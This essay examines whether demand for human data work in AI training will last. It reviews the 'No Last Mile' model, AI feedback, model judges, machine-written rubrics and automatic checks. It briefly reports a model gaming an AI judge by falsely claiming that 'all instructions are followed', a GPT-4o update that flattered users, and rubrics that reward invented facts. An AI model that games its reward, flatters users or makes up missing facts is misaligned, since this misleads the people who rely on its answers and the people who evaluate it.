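*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit argument that demand will last. micro1's page for the paper lists Ali Ansari as the company's founder and chief executive and Mark Esposito as its chief economist. micro1 sells human data, so both men would benefit if customers and investors accepted the conclusion. The other two authors are at Berkeley and Harvard.

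In their model, some workers produce ordinary goods and services. The others do human-data work, such as writing rubrics, auditing AI systems and handling unusual cases. This work adds to a stock of AI capability, k, which makes the ordinary workers more productive. Part of the stock wears out every year:

next year's k = (1 - d)k + ηL

Here L is the amount of human-data work, η is the capability that each unit of work adds, and d is the share of capability that wears out. In the long run the stock of capability stays constant, so human-data work adds as much capability as wears out.

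Workers move between the two kinds of work until both pay the same. An hour of human-data work is worth the extra output that its capability produces over the following years, counting later years for less. Setting that value equal to the ordinary wage gives

s = gd/(gd + (1 - a)(r + d))

- s is the share of all labour in the economy that goes into human-data work.
- g measures how strongly capability affects productivity: a 1% larger stock raises output by about g%.
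- d is the yearly rate at which capability wears out.
- a is capital's share in production, which leaves 1 - a for labour.
- r is the yearly discount rate, which sets how much less a later year counts.

With g = 0.1, d = 0.2, a = 1/3 and r = 0.05, gd is 0.02 and the other term is 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.167, so s is 0.02/0.187, or about 10.7%. Ansari and colleagues use a lower range for g, 0.02 to 0.08, which they call deliberately conservative. With g = 0.05, the middle of their range, s is 5.7%. They drew 200,000 random combinations of the four inputs and got an average of 5.85%, with 80% of the results between 3.1% and 8.5%. They summarise this as 5 to 7% and regard it as a lower bound. Raising the upper limit for g to 0.12 would increase the average to about 8%.

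In *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market*, Ansari (2026) arrives at such a large figure because he takes a share of all work in the economy rather than of labs' budgets. He puts the world's spending on labour at about $50 trillion a year. Five percent of that is $2.5 trillion, which he reduces to about $1 trillion because companies would never buy or sell much of the work. The vendors' latest revenue figures add up to about $7.8 billion, less than 1% of $1 trillion.

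The formula doesn't contain η, so if better tools let each hour of human work add twice as much capability, s would stay the same because the economy would build twice as large a stock. The model therefore predicts lasting demand even as each unit of capability needs less human work. But this prediction follows from the model's assumed equation for productivity, in which capability contributes a fixed fraction of output however much of it there is. Under a different equation, a drop in the human work needed per unit of capability could raise or lower s.

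### Two assumptions behind the result

If capability never wore out, d would be zero and so would s. Some decay is plausible because tax laws change, software companies release new versions, and labs revise their standards, which OpenAI's contractors have complained about. But nobody has measured the rate. Ansari and colleagues assume 8% to 25% a year and suggest estimating it from how often rubrics stop working. If d were 2%, with g at 0.05 and the other inputs as before, s would be 2.1%.

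The other assumption is that only human-data work adds to capability, k. A language model that read a new tax law and wrote its own practice tasks would also add to it. Suppose such machines added, at no cost, the same amount each year as 6% of the workforce could. The human share would then fall from 10.7% to 5.4% with the same inputs. If the machines added the same amount as 12% of the workforce could, the human share would fall to zero, even though capability still wore out at 20% a year.

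Every random draw includes decay and excludes machine renewal, so the draws can't test either assumption. In his essay, Ansari openly assumes that frontier models can't learn without human data. He argues that even when a model trains on its own output, people set the goals and decide what counts as good. This is a reasonable argument that people will remain necessary, but setting goals might take only a few hundred people, far fewer than 5% of the world's workforce.

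In the essay, published a month before the paper, Ansari used a different method to estimate about 5%. He assumed that people would spend a quarter of their working time on actual work rather than communication and coordination, and that a fifth of that work would produce structured data. The two estimates agree, but neither confirms the other, because both depend on inputs that Ansari helped choose.

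### AI feedback and model judges

Demand for human feedback could fall if AI feedback replaces it. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, people write a list of principles, a model produces two answers, and an AI evaluator picks the one that follows the principles better. The evaluator's choices then train the reward model in place of human choices.

In 2024, Harrison Lee and colleagues compared models trained on AI feedback with models trained on human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, cites their work as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) adds that AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct. Nobody appears to have repeated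 the comparison with current models on expert tasks. In 2025, the Skywork researchers compared AI and human labels directly and found that a language model alone did somewhat worse than people alone.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* notes that people often describe human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI feedback as less noisy but more biased. If so, AI feedback's low price helps less than it seems, because collecting more ratings averages out random errors but not bias. Human ratings are biased too, though, for example toward answers formatted as lists.

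A model judge scores answers directly, and experts can agree with most of its scores. In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts reviewed the scores that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 had given to 100 pieces of writing, and agreed with 90.3% of the scores. But the experts saw each judge's score and reasoning first. Agreement would probably have been lower if they had scored the writing themselves, because Wu's experiment with swapped choices suggests that people accept too much of what they see.

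*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges against marks that people had given independently. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wanted a model that follows complicated instructions, and they bought human marks from Surge to train a judge. They measured agreement using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge misses correct marks or adds wrong ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.515 before training on the marks and 0.728 after. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without that training, so a lab with a good enough judge may not need to buy human marks.

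The untrained judge also caused a problem in training, because the model learned to get undeserved high rewards by adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. He and colleagues fixed this by using the trained judge and adding a criterion against such claims, which they wrote after reading the model's answers. People still had to notice the problem, but their one-sentence criterion then applied to every prompt.

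Once people have written the criteria, machine marking is extremely cheap. *Autorubric* describes training a small model on instructions and expert criteria from *AdvancedIF*, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Over 50 training steps, the judge marked about 12,800 answers against seven or eight criteria each, roughly 95,000 marks in all, for about $12. At 30 seconds per mark and $50 an hour, human marking would have cost about $40,000.

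### Machine-written rubrics

Writing the criteria is harder to automate than marking answers against them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Language models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human one. The table shows how often four of the models picked the answer that people preferred.

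| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven models in this comparison scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Writing more rubrics per prompt barely helped. The gap was widest on safety, where Gemini 3 Flash was right 25.3% of the time with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones, although only about 80 pairs concerned safety.

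One prompt is a question about what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years, with no interest rate given. Under the human-written rubric, an answer earns credit for asking for the rate. The machine-written rubric gives credit for correct arithmetic, so an answer that invents a 3% rate and calculates correctly scores better. A lab that trained on machine-written rubrics like this one would teach its model to make up missing facts.

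These results exaggerate the usual gap because the researchers picked difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges did worse than chance. The models also date from early 2026 or earlier.

In actual training the difference was much smaller. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, training with the physicians' rubrics led to a score of 34.8%. Machine-written rubrics led to 35.9% when the model that wrote them could see a reference answer, and 32.0% when it couldn't. The 1.1-point lead over the physicians' rubrics is too small to mean much. But the reference answers stood in for expert knowledge, so this method may only shift experts from writing rubrics to writing good answers.

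*RubricRAG* (2026) finds that models writing rubrics without examples miss the fine clinical detail in human-written ones. Retrieving rubrics for similar questions helped, but this uses earlier human work.

A limited purchase of human rubrics can be used to train a model that writes more of them. He et al. bought several thousand from Surge and used them to train a rubric writer, whose F1 agreement with human rubrics rose from 0.639 to 0.790. A trained judge then used the writer's rubrics to grade Llama 4 Maverick during training. The share of test prompts on which Maverick met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. They did not train another model directly on human rubrics for comparison, so the loss in quality from using generated ones is unknown. Surge's workers still wrote the training prompts and the test.

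Vendors are automating rubric writing themselves. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Handshake that drafts five rubrics for a prompt and tests each criterion on answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If the stronger model meets a criterion in 80% of cases and the weaker one in 30%, the criterion has an edge of 0.5. The system keeps the draft with the highest average edge, adds criteria for requirements the draft missed, and removes any criterion with an edge below -0.1.

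The rubrics ranked answers 9% more consistently with expert rubrics than the best rival generator's rubrics did. A model trained on them scored 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on a rival's. Neither figure shows how training on them compares with training on human rubrics, which Tkachenko and colleagues still call the gold standard. Another weakness is that the edge rule will remove a criterion against flattery if the stronger model flatters users more than the weaker one, because the criterion will then have a negative edge.

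In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) had experts write general guidance once. GPT-5.6 Sol then researched the correct values and wrote a rubric for each question, and Claude Opus 5 checked every source and calculation. The company's own analysts preferred these rubrics in a blind review. They are not neutral judges, since the system is meant to follow their firm's standards, but human rubric writers also follow their customers' standards. A person has to step in when the two models can't produce a rubric that passes all the checks, and experts also screened the 200 reusable task descriptions that the system draws on.

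### Automatic checks

Automatic checks drove much of the progress in programming and mathematics, and they don't require a person to mark each attempt. However, nobody appears to have published an experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trains one model on automatic checks and another on human judgement for the same tasks.

Tests by He and colleagues give an indirect comparison. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on it before training and 90.0% afterwards. The same training raised its score by 6.7 points on the test with human-written criteria, which includes requirements for tone and style. A lab that relied on IFEval would have seen almost nothing left to improve. But the human-written test was harder by design, because the researchers kept only prompts on which a model had failed.

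People still have to write and repair automatic checks. Scale's engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro, or about 50 minutes for each of the 480 tasks that the project repaired or removed. A lab can then run the checks millions of times, so they greatly reduce the human work per attempt.

According to 茄子, some researchers think environments may replace human feedback in certain cases, while Mercor says experts remain irreplaceable in difficult, high-stakes fields such as law. Mercor has prepared for this change by buying Deeptune, which builds environments, so it would earn money either way.

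### Data from users and in-house work

Labs can also learn from their users, who rate answers without pay. The best-documented recent case is the GPT-4o update that flattered users, which OpenAI had trained partly on their ratings. The update was a product failure, but it was not a controlled comparison of users with paid raters. Users are probably better at judging whether an answer solved their problem than whether a medical claim is true. If labs relied on users more, they would spend less on vendors, but their models would still depend on human judgement.

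Moving the work in-house also shifts spending away from vendors without reducing the need for people. A lab that hires its own doctors needs the same number of hours from them but keeps the vendor's margin. In the earlier example, the vendor charged $150 an hour and paid the doctor $100. If recruiting, software and checking cost the lab $10 million a year, it would save money after 200,000 hours that year, enough for 20,000 rubrics at ten hours each. Labs reportedly order that many or more for a single training run.

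Ansari argues that most organisations will find it unprofitable to produce data in-house because of the fixed costs and the difficulty of producing good data. His argument is convincing for a law firm, but less so for a frontier lab with large, steady orders. A lab that needs haemophilia specialists for three weeks would probably still use a vendor. No public experiment compares the quality of in-house and purchased data. 茄子 mentions in-house production only as a risk to Mercor's future growth.

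### Spending data that would separate the views

Vendors' revenue doesn't show whether demand for human feedback will last. It falls when a lab hires its own experts, even if the amount of human work stays the same, and it can rise while each improvement takes less work. It also includes money from customers other than labs. According to 茄子, Mercor expects makers of foundation models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from 91%. Labs' spending could still rise. They were paying Mercor at a rate of about $1.1 billion a year in early 2026, and a third of its revenue would exceed that if total revenue passed $3.4 billion.

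Records would be more useful if they counted the hours of human work in each field, including work by labs' own employees. They should also distinguish work that teaches a model something new from work that keeps an existing ability up to date, because the "No Last Mile" result depends on the second kind.

| Record | If only people can renew abilities | If machines can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly human hours in fields where the model already does well | Level off above zero | Fall towards zero |
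| Scores on newly written questions after a lab stops buying human work in a field | Fall as the field changes | Hold steady |
| Total human hours after a better rubric-writing model appears | Change little, as more output per hour meets more demand | Fall |

A lab could test whether machine-written tasks and rubrics can replace human work. It could take 20 fields in which its model does well, choose ten at random, and rely on machine-written material in those ten for a year while it kept buying human work in the others. Experts who had no part in the training would then write new test questions in all 20. The lab would also have to count the hours its own staff spent correcting the machine-written material, or it would overestimate how much human work had been replaced.
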